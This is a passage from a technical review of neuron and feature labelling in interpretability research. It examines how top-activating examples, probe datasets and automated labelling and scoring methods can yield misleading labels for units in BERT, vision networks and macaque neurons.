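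which is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The difference is in the predicted direction, but 0.026 is very close to zero. The histograms may overlap so little partly because each contains few values. Even so, these scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that the patterns come primarily from neighbourhoods. The researchers also acknowledge that a high score could come from a concept with a consistent direction through the whole space.

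A few unusual sentences also appear in many top tens. One Quora question about a lyric on a Dr. Dre track was in the top ten for 56 units, and the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Someone who labels one unit at a time wouldn't notice this, so it helps to check how many units share the same top examples. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the sentences, so outliers don't fully explain it.

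### Do any directions keep their meaning?

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
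- A local concept has a cluster but no direction. Sentences with formulas lie close together, but they don't become steadily more common along any line.

A label such as "song meanings" usually implies a global concept, since it's supposed to describe the unit on any input. Ten top-activating sentences aren't enough to identify which of the three kinds of concept they come from, because each kind could produce ten similar sentences.

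The researchers therefore looked at whole corpora, using individual tokens, including punctuation marks, as a rough stand-in for concepts. They used the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each unit, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal parts, and counted how often each token appeared in each part. They called a unit and a token a monotonic pair if the token's count rose at every step or fell at every step.

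Between 23% and 30% of pairs were monotonic in any one corpus, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four. Five different counts can come in $5! = 120$ orders, and two of those are monotonic, so the chance rate for one corpus is

$$\frac{2}{5!}=\frac{2}{120}\approx 1.7\%$$

The 1.9% looks no better than this, but the right comparison is with the chance of passing four times. For a token's count to rise in all four corpora or fall in all four, the probability is

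$$2\times\left(\frac{1}{120}\right)^4\approx\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

The 1.9% includes some unit-token pairs that rose in one corpus and fell in another. About 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four corpora. With 768 units and 915 tokens there are about 700,000 pairs, so roughly 11,000 moved consistently, whereas chance alone would produce practically none.

A stricter comparison accounts for the pass rate in each corpus, which is about a quarter of pairs. If passing in one corpus were independent of passing in another, about 0.06% of pairs would be in the same direction in all four. The observed share is about 25 times higher, so some directions do keep part of their meaning across corpora.

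The tokens that passed most often were the double quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was", so these directions may reflect grammar or the type of sentence more than its topic. But common words also pass the test more easily. A token that appears only 100 times in a corpus averages 20 occurrences per part, and random variation of four or five could easily hide a real trend. A pair can also pass with a very small trend if the trend is steady, so passing doesn't make the word a good label for the unit.

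Requiring the same pattern in a second dataset rules out most pairs. Of the pairs that were monotonic in Books, about 32% were also monotonic in the same direction in Wikipedia, and only about 6% held that direction in all four corpora.

### What should a unit's theme be compared with?

In a study of text by Bolukbasi and colleagues, blind annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for units. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same thing for images eight years earlier. Among handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction were nearly all 5s, and those for another were all 2s. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to share a meaning. However, Szegedy and colleagues showed only a few rows of pictures, without counts or blind judges.

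A theme in the top images is weak evidence that the unit has a special role, because the top images for a random direction in the same layer may also share a theme. Comparing the unit with random directions, using the same dataset, is a stricter test than comparing its top images with nine random images. A researcher could mix sets of top images for units with sets for random directions, have people judge them without knowing which is which, and compare how often they find a theme. If the rates are the same, the themes mostly reflect how the layer groups similar images.

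A tie would only mean that the researcher had no reason to choose the unit over thousands of other directions. The labels could still be true, because a random direction could respond reliably to round strokes, and "round stroke" would then be a true label for it.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found that units do beat random directions on a stricter test. They used a dataset called Broden, in which people have labelled objects, parts, textures and other concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. In each image, they marked the area above the threshold and compared it with the area of each concept. The match is the intersection over union (IoU):

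$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest intersection over union (IoU), and called the unit a detector for that concept if the IoU was above 0.04. It then replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. This rotation loses no information, because a later layer could reverse it. But the directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in two networks.

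These results are compatible with those of Szegedy and colleagues. A direction's top ten images can share a theme even if the direction also responds to many other things in lower-ranked images, which would lower its IoU. Bau and colleagues also counted distinct concepts, so ten directions that all matched "sky" would count once. The number of directions that match some concept may therefore have fallen by less than 80%.

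The activation function may be why units match concepts better than random directions do. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation on ResNet-50 and found the same advantage for units. The advantage disappeared in modified versions with no activation function at that point in the network, though those versions had far fewer matching units even before the rotation. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages patterns to line up with individual units.

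The BERT result may not hold for every vision network. The 768 numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied don't come directly from an activation function such as a ReLU, so there was less reason to expect the units to differ from random directions. Units in a ReLU layer may do better than random directions, and a researcher can easily check this for the layer in question.

### One network, two sets of image labels

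The best evidence from vision comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using two different probe datasets. One was ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103. The network was the same both times. They compared the labels of 123 units that passed the IoU threshold in both datasets, including these:

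| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | Runway | 0.071 | Airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | Television | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 units (49%) with very different labels in the paper's main text, but 69 (56%) in its appendix. Deciding which labels are "very different" takes some judgement. They counted "runway" and "airplane" as similar, for example, although these are different things that often appear together.

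Many of the disagreements involve a label that barely passed the threshold. For unit 257, the label "tent" had an IoU of 0.042, while "bus" had 0.279. Someone who saw only the two labels might think they were equally well supported. The disagreement over unit 446 is harder to explain, because both of its labels passed comfortably.

Part of the disagreement comes from how common each concept is. By construction, a unit's marked area covers about 0.5% of the dataset. If a concept covers a smaller share, its IoU can't exceed that share divided by 0.5%, even if the unit responds to every example. A concept must therefore cover at least 0.02% of the dataset to reach an IoU of 0.04.

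Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If dogs filled an average of 3% of the images they appear in, they would cover 0.36% of Pascal and 0.015% of ADE20k, so the maximum IoU for "dog" would be 0.72 in Pascal and 0.03 in ADE20k. Even a perfect dog detector couldn't get the label "dog" from ADE20k. It would go unlabelled or get the name of something more common there.

The two datasets also show the same things in different settings. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. The available labels differ too, because Network Dissection can only choose from concepts that people have marked in the dataset. Bau and colleagues show a unit that people labelled "horizontal lines" and their program labelled "crosswalk".

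The units could also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept, and each dataset could bring out a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels. But a unit that responds equally to pool tables and horses would miss the threshold for horses in any dataset where horses are rare enough. A better test would show the unit equal numbers of pictures of each and compare the activations.

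Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a result similar to BERT's dataset-level directions. For each of 32 concepts, they trained a simple classifier on the network's activations, once with each dataset, and compared the two learned directions. Both classifiers usually recognised the concept well, but the average cosine similarity between their directions was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Part of the difference could come from the training method, because when activations are correlated, very different directions can give nearly the same predictions. Testing each direction on the other dataset would show how much of the difference matters.

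One recommendation is to use a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense if the goal is to describe how the network normally behaves. If the network will be used on other kinds of images, researchers should search those too, because units may respond to things that are rare in the training data.

### How strong is the evidence for vision?

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replication of the BERT experiment on a vision network, though it may have missed one. Such a study would find the top images for the same units in several photograph collections, then have people judge the images without knowing whether they came from units, random directions or random selection. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that a program's labels depend on the dataset, but their program measured overlap with marked areas of images. People's labels for top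 images might vary less across datasets than the program's, because people could write "dark lines" for each dataset, or vary more, because people can name any theme they notice.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) give one example that resembles neuron 221 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They found a feature in CLIP that responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched DINOv2's features for a similar one. The feature they found was active on the Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images were of lamps, so they concluded that it doesn't reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

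The conclusion is sensible, but the example isn't strong evidence of an illusion. The researchers chose from a large set of features, some of which would respond to a handful of Brazilian pictures by chance. The lamps don't establish what the feature detects either, since they are only the top images from another dataset.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels for 19 units with the ADE20K dataset and 32 with SUN2012. But it used a different network with each dataset, so the difference could come from the dataset or the network.

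In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) tested how stable labels are within a single probe dataset. They made 100 versions of the dataset by drawing images from it at random, with repeats allowed, and labelled each unit of a ResNet-50 with each version. For each unit, they reported the smallest group of labels that covered at least 95 of the 100 results. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than the CLIP-based method in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022).

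This procedure shows whether a label depends on a few particular images, but not what would happen with a different kind of image. Resampling a collection of holiday photographs never produces a city street, so the rigging unit could be labelled "sailing boat" all 100 times. A researcher might then be more confident in the label, even though it would change if someone searched a different dataset.

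Yan and colleagues also calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value, assuming that the probe images are a random sample of the images the researcher cares about. One such score is the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. If the dataset has $n$ images and a share $\rho$ of them contain the concept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is no larger than

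$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

For dogs and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives an error limit of 0.04 in Pascal and 0.14 in ADE20k, although ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. Since guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, an error of 0.14 could change which label looks best. Typical errors would be smaller than these limits. The formula covers only the error from limited sampling, and using the wrong kind of images adds further error.

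There is good evidence in both vision and language that the dataset affects the label. The only direct evidence that people see clear but conflicting themes comes from a small experiment on the final layer of one language model. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing. It is reasonable to expect the problem in vision networks too, but not to assume that it's as common there.

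### Would a broad, mixed dataset solve the problem?

If narrow datasets cause the problem, searching a broad one seems natural, and newer methods make this easy. *CLIP-Dissect* can use any collection of images, several collections together, or unlabelled pictures from the internet. A mixed dataset is more likely to contain whatever activates a unit most, and its top images activate the unit at least as strongly as those from any of its parts. A mixed dataset is therefore a better choice than a narrow one for someone who can do only one search.

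Mixing datasets can hide a disagreement between them without resolving it. Broden, the dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled, includes images from both ADE20k and Pascal. Searching it gives each unit a single label, which would not show that unit 239 is a "pool table" unit in one part and a "horse" unit in the other.

Pooling two corpora can hide one of the themes they suggest for a unit, and in BERT this could happen often. For every unit and every pair of corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the unit's top ten activations in one corpus with the range in the other. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so the pooled top ten would come from just one corpus.

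The relative sizes of the four corpora also matter. QNLI has about 9% of their sentences, so even if activations were distributed identically in all four, it would supply only about one of the pooled top ten sentences on average, too few for anyone to notice a theme.

A mixed dataset can also have very few examples of each concept. Broden has 468 types of scene, with an average of 38 images each. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will get a low score, however clear the concept is to people.

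Searching the datasets separately and comparing the results is more informative than pooling them. Suppose a researcher searches for the rigging unit's top images in 10,000 holiday photographs and in 10,000 pictures of city streets. The first search finds sailing boats, with activations from 7 to 9, and the second finds tram wires, with activations from 5 to 6. Together, the boats and the wires suggest "thin dark lines against a bright sky", a label that neither dataset would have suggested alone. If the researcher had pooled the photographs, the top nine images would still all have been boats.

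The researcher should compare the activations as well as the themes. Every dataset has ten images that activate the unit most, even if it contains nothing that the unit detects. If the street pictures had reached an activation of only 0.5, their theme might just be whatever in that dataset happened to activate the unit most, and the researcher shouldn't change the label to fit it.

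## How do labels made from top images fare when they are tested?

A single layer can have thousands of units, too many for a person to label, so researchers have written programs that return a word or phrase for each unit. Most of these programs work from the unit's top images, as a person would, so someone still has to test whether the label describes the unit on other images. A label can do well on one test and badly on another.

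### How programs write labels

Some programs match images to text using a network such as CLIP, which gives a picture and a phrase similar embeddings (lists of numbers) if the phrase fits the picture. SemanticLens averages the embeddings of a unit's top images and picks the candidate label whose embedding is closest to that average. Other programs write captions. MILAN uses a small network trained for the purpose, and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) uses ready-made language models. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, can also generate new images or edit existing ones before it describes the unit.

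Co-occurrence misleads these programs as well as people. If a unit responds to cartons, and many cartons in the probe dataset have a cat inside, a program may label the unit "cat". FALCON was an early attempt to avoid this with contrast images, which resemble the top images but barely activate the unit. It listed words for the top images and words for the contrast images, then deleted any word on both lists.

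Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, object that this can delete a word that is partly right. They also report that only about 20% of units met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, which is why it moved on to labelling groups of units. Their own method, CSP, works like this:

1. It takes the unit's 30 top images.
2. For each one, it finds the most similar image in the probe dataset that activates the unit less than average.
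3. It subtracts from each top image's embedding the part that it shares with the contrast image.
4. It adds up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the candidate label that fits the total best.

If $\phi(x^+)$ is the embedding of a top image and $\phi(x^-)$ is that of its contrast image, both scaled to length 1, step 3 gives

$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

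where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for cartons and one for cats. A cat in a carton might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a cat on a sofa (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6. With $\gamma=1$ the subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), and with $\gamma=0.5$ it leaves (0.6, 0.4). "Carton" wins either way.

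The probe dataset has to contain suitable contrast images. The holiday photographs would work well for the rigging unit, because 340 of the 400 boats barely activate it. A unit for dogs' eyes would be harder to test, because few photographs show a dog's face without its eyes.

Subtraction can also remove too much. For one feature that responded to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared removed most of the embedding's information about animals, and CSP labelled the feature "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

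Contrast images can help a captioning program too. Bouanani and colleagues gave a captioning network a grid of nine top images for each of 200 features, either alone or with a grid of nine contrast images, and asked for three labels per feature. With the contrast images, the network produced 529 distinct labels out of 600, compared with 390 without them. The labels were also slightly longer, averaging 13.1 characters instead of 10.7. Variety and length don't show that labels are accurate, but the labels made with contrast images also predicted the features' activations significantly better for all but one of the captioning networks they tried.

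### Why top images pass the wrong labels

One way to check a label is to show people the unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures recall (of the images that activate the unit, the share that fit the label) but not precision (of the images that fit the label, the share that activate the unit). It also leaves out all the weaker activations.

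Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of animals, including 100 of dogs. A unit outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. The label "animal" fits all of its top images, so a person who sees only those images has no reason to reject it. But 900 of the 1,000 animal images don't activate the unit.

Correlation across the whole dataset exposes the mistake. Let $p_a$ be the share of images that activate the unit, $p_c$ the share that fit the label, and $p_{ac}$ the share that do both. For a unit that is either on or off, the correlation is

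$$\rho=\frac{p_{ac}-p_a\,p_c}{\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_c(1-p_c)}}$$

For "animal" this is

$$\rho=\frac{0.01-0.01\times0.1}{\sqrt{0.01\times0.99\times0.1\times0.9}}\approx0.30$$

and for "dog" it is exactly 1.

A label can also be too narrow. Suppose 10 of the dogs are golden retrievers, and the unit responds very slightly more strongly to them than to other dogs. The top nine images then all show golden retrievers, which suggests the label "golden retriever". That label's correlation with the unit is about 0.31, nearly as low as for "animal".

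Another way to test a label is to measure how often the unit is active on images that don't fit it. Researchers who use concept induction, which searches a hierarchy of concepts for one that fits the images activating a unit, call this the label's error margin. In the example, "golden retriever" has an error margin of only 0.9%, because the unit is active on 90 of the 9,990 other images, but those 90 make up 90% of the images that activate the unit. The error margin also can't show that a label is too broad. For "animal" it is zero, because only animals activate the unit.

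An error margin is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. Suppose a unit is active on 80% of the images that fit its label and on 5% of those that don't. If 1% of the dataset fits the label, only about 14% of the images that activate the unit fit it. If half the dataset fits the label, about 94% do.

### Scoring a label on the whole dataset

The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) scores a label by the correlation between a unit's activation on each image and people's judgements of whether the labelled concept is there. Unlike the Machine Interpretability Score, this measure tests a particular label, and it does so across the whole range of activations.

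Testing a single label by having three people check each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand units could cost about $1 million. Checking a random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. Each ImageNet category makes up 0.1% of the validation images, so a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of a given category.

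Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. An image is informative if it contributes a lot to the correlation. That depends on whether the image contains the concept, which nobody knows until people have looked at it, so the researchers used SigLIP to estimate it. The chance of drawing image $x$ is

$$q(x)=0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)+0.2\,p(x)$$

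where $p(x)$ is an equal chance for every image. The other term, $q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)$, is proportional to the size of the product of two numbers: how far the unit's activation is from its average, and how far SigLIP's estimate for the concept is from its average. An image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample then counts for one twentieth as much. This correction keeps the estimate fair even if SigLIP is wrong about an image, though a bad guide makes the estimate less precise.

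The other problem is that crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, which greatly lowers the measured correlation when a concept is rare. In the dog example, one worker per image with that error rate would correctly mark 77 of the 100 dogs and wrongly mark 2,277 of the 9,900 other images. The correlation between these marks and the unit's activations would be only 0.13, even though "dog" is a perfect label.

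Taking a majority vote helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule instead. If $\pi$ is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, and $R$ is the set of answers, the probability afterwards is

$$P(\text{present}\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid\text{present})\,\pi}{P(R\mid\text{present})\,\pi+P(R\mid\text{absent})\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the prior $\pi$ is 5% and two of three workers say the concept is present. A majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 15%. If all three say so, the probability rises to 66%. The researchers could also replace the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. If that estimate is 50%, two votes give a probability of 77%.

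Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayes' rule reduced the number of answers needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the study's cost by a factor of about 40, from around $90,000 to $2,160. The $2,160 paid for 1,000 labels, each checked on 180 images by three people.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten units of ResNet-50 for which ImageNet's categories provided the correct answers. With 180 images and three workers per image, the estimated correlation was typically off by about 20% with SigLIP's estimates in Bayes' rule and about 25% without them. A true correlation of 0.20 might be estimated as 0.16 or 0.24. This is accurate enough to compare averages over a hundred units, but a score for a single unit is only a rough estimate.

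### Five labelling methods compared

The main study covered 100 random units from the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. It compared five methods:

- CLIP-Dissect, which matches a unit's activations to text with CLIP.
- INVERT, which looks for the category name that best separates images with high activations from images with low ones.
- DnD, which captions the top images.
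- MAIA, the agent that can also generate and edit images.
- Linear explanations, here limited to one concept each.

The table shows the average correlation between the labels and the units. The first two columns of scores combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimates, and the last replaces those estimates with a fixed 5%.

| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | Vision transformer, with SigLIP | Both networks, without SigLIP |
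|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.081 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.072 |

Linear explanations ranked first, probably because they were the only ones fitted to the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that DnD and MAIA did worse because they concentrate on the top images and produce labels that are too specific. They also think these two methods' labels vary more in quality from unit to unit. MAIA still produced some of the best individual labels, such as "vibrant green elements in nature" for one ResNet-50 unit.

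Bouanani and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that labels based on top images are often too broad. Both complaints can be right, because a program that captions the top images may include details that only the strongest examples share, as with the golden retrievers, while a program that matches images to a list of words may just pick the word for the most prominent object.

The lead of linear explanations is less certain than it looks in the first two columns, because a SigLIP network chose their labels and a related SigLIP network contributed to the scores. Without SigLIP's estimates (last column), linear explanations still came first in both networks, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer significant (p = 0.06 in ResNet-50 and p = 0.43 in the vision transformer). However, leaving out SigLIP's estimates also makes the scores less accurate, as the test on ten units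 showed.

All the scores are low. A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. The scores are low partly because workers made mistakes, which lower the measured correlation even for a good label. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the vision transformer's. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 in the earlier test, although those labels were chosen to be clear.

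Many units also need more than one concept to describe them. One ResNet-50 unit, for example, responded to both trains and invertebrates. With SigLIP as the judge instead of the workers, linear explanations for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.24 with one concept and 0.38 with several. Some units were much easier to label. Several in the vision transformer had labels with a correlation above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to mountain goats such as the Alpine ibex.

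Using SigLIP instead of people is cheap, and its error was only about 15% higher than that of the human study, so the researchers could score more methods. MILAN, which captions only the top images, had the lowest scores, at 0.092 in ResNet-50 and 0.019 in the vision transformer. The comparison in the vision transformer was partly unfair because MILAN needs an activation map as input, and the units there had only one relevant number per image. The researchers had to fill a map with copies of that number.

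A more practical test gave a similar ranking. For each category in a new dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name, then measured how well the unit's activation identified that category. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the average AUROC was 0.79 for linear explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for DnD. Labels with low correlations can therefore still help someone find a useful unit.

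### Testing a label with new images

Instead of asking people about existing images, a researcher can give the label to an image generator and see whether the new pictures activate the unit. CoSy, a framework for evaluating labels, works this way, and Bouanani and colleagues used the same approach. They calculated two scores. The first is the unit's average activation on the $M$ generated images $\tilde{x}_m$, divided by its highest activation on any image in the probe dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

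$$\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a(\tilde{x}_m)}{\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}a(x)}$$

The second score is the AUROC, here the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph. It matters because any label would score well on the first if the unit were active on almost everything.

Suppose the generator draws different animals in the same proportions as the made-up dataset of 10,000 images. The labels for the dog unit would then score as follows:

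| Label | Share of top images that fit | Average activation on generated images, relative to maximum | AUROC | Correlation on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 100% | 1.00 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Golden retriever | 100% | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.31 |

For a unit that detects dogs, testing with generated images shows that the label "animal" is too broad, because most of the animals in the images aren't dogs. The same test doesn't show that "golden retriever" is too narrow, because every golden retriever activates the unit. Only the correlation is low for both labels.

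This helps to explain the results for CSP. Bouanani and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 200 units from each of four sets: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP network. Here are the averages over the four sets when each method could choose from ImageNet's category names and from captions written with the help of contrast images:

| Method | Average activation on generated images, relative to maximum | AUROC | Correlation on photographs |
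|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Linear explanations | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| SemanticLens | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

CSP was best at finding labels that produce strong activations, by a statistically significant margin. Its gain in AUROC was small, and linear explanations kept the highest correlation. The contrast therefore seems to help a program name something that strongly activates the unit, but it helps much less with describing the unit's whole range, because CSP still starts from the top 30 images.

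One of CSP's successes was a feature whose top images nearly all showed spiders. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated pictures of spiders barely activated it. The contrast images included spiders and insects but no webs, and CSP labelled the feature "spider web". The fifth-highest image showed a web without a spider, so a careful viewer might have reached the same label.

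Much of the improvement came from having more labels to choose from. Adding captions written from the top images alone raised the average activation by 8% across the methods, and adding captions written with contrast images raised it by 10%. Writing better candidate labels may therefore matter as much as choosing between them.

The results were less favourable for a network that detects skin cancer. There was no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so Bouanani and colleagues could measure only the correlation. With eight diagnoses as the candidate labels, CSP at full strength scored 0.12 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.21. The top images and the contrast images were so alike that the subtraction removed useful information. With $\gamma=0.5$ and extra labels written with contrast images, CSP scored 0.25 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.23. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference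 is only weak evidence that CSP was better.

The generator can also make a false label look true. Someone who labels the rigging unit "sailing boat" might use a generator to make pictures of sailing boats. If the generator always produces tall masts against a bright sky, every picture will activate the unit and the label will score highly. A researcher could generate boats under trees or with their masts down, but would need some suspicion about what the unit detects to think of doing so.

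Comparing generated images with photographs adds another problem, because the generated images may have smoother textures, more saturated colours or a more central subject. A unit that responds to any of these would have a high AUROC with almost any label. A better comparison would use images that the same generator made from other units' labels, so that both groups share its visual style.

### Neurons in a monkey's brain

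In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to real macaque neurons, 438 in V1, the first area of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, further along the visual pathway. A monkey can't view a million images, so they used "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict each neuron's response, using recordings made while the monkeys viewed natural images.

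For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through its digital twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model, captioned each image in detail, then compared the captions and wrote one short description of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, turned these descriptions into new pictures. The researchers adjusted the pictures' position, size and orientation to suit the neuron, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

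For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, pictures generated from the description of what excites them pushed the predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random ImageNet images did this for only about 10%. For 97.6% of the V4 neurons, pictures based on the description of what suppresses them pushed the predicted response below the 5th percentile. In V1, the exciting pictures worked about as well, but the suppressing ones worked for only 56% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that what suppresses a V1 neuron may be too simple or too fine-grained to put into words.

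A single random natural image has, by definition, only a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, so the 10% rate for random images suggests that something in the procedure slightly raises the rate for any image. That effect is far too small to explain a rate of 96%. Pictures generated from a different neuron's description would be a stricter comparison than random images, because they would show how much of the success depends on describing the right neuron.

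The test shows that the descriptions can produce strong responses, but not that they are complete. In the A-and-B example, the unit's 95th percentile activation is about 5. Pictures of A give activations of about 10, so the label "A" would pass easily. Pictures of B give activations of about 5, so "B" would pass only about half the time, although it is the better single label.

The descriptions also depend on ImageNet as the probe dataset. If ImageNet lacks the pattern that activates a neuron most strongly, a description of the best available substitute could still produce responses above the 95th percentile, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

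The predicted responses come from the digital twins, not the monkeys' brains. A digital twin could mispredict responses to generated pictures, which may differ from anything in its training data. The same mistake could then affect the predictions for every picture made from a description. Showing the monkeys a few of the generated pictures would test this directly.

### High scores without reading the label

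The way a researcher assembles the test images can also reveal the answers. The clearest evidence comes from language models, where the examples are passages of text instead of images. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests of labels for sparse-autoencoder features in these models.

In one common test, a language model reads a feature's label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Half of the score depends on the model accepting passages where the feature is active, and half on it rejecting passages where the feature is inactive, so guessing scores 0.5.

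Chen looked at stored tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Each passage that activated a feature was 17 tokens long, and the software had usually cut it so that the strongest activation fell in the middle. The middle token was therefore nearly always marked in these passages but rarely in the others. Accepting every passage with a marked middle token, without using the label, scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

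The stored tests didn't record which tokens had been marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the software had placed marks at random in the inactive passages, the rule would have scored 0.880, much closer to the judges' score. But counting the marks, which doesn't depend on where they were, scored 0.969.

In a different test, published by OpenAI, a model uses a label to predict a neuron's activation on every token. The files list the passages with the highest activations first. Without using the label, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none in the rest gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. Chen found this rule only after looking at the data.

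The judges may not have used such shortcuts. Chen found 16 examples for each judge in which the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges rarely chose that answer, though this is a small sample. Still, a score of 0.838 is weaker evidence for a set of labels than it appears, because a rule can score 0.979 without using the labels.

Chen also built a fairer test by cutting passages at random places, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. On 49 features, the best rule based on position now had a correlation of only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, reached 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 when Chen swapped the labels between features, so the score here clearly depended on the labels.

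Tests on images could have similar flaws. If the active examples are patches cut around the strongest activation and the inactive ones are random crops, the active patches will more often have an object in the middle. A program could then score well by classifying any patch with a central object as active, whatever the label. Repeating the test with labels swapped between units would show how much of the score depends on the labels.
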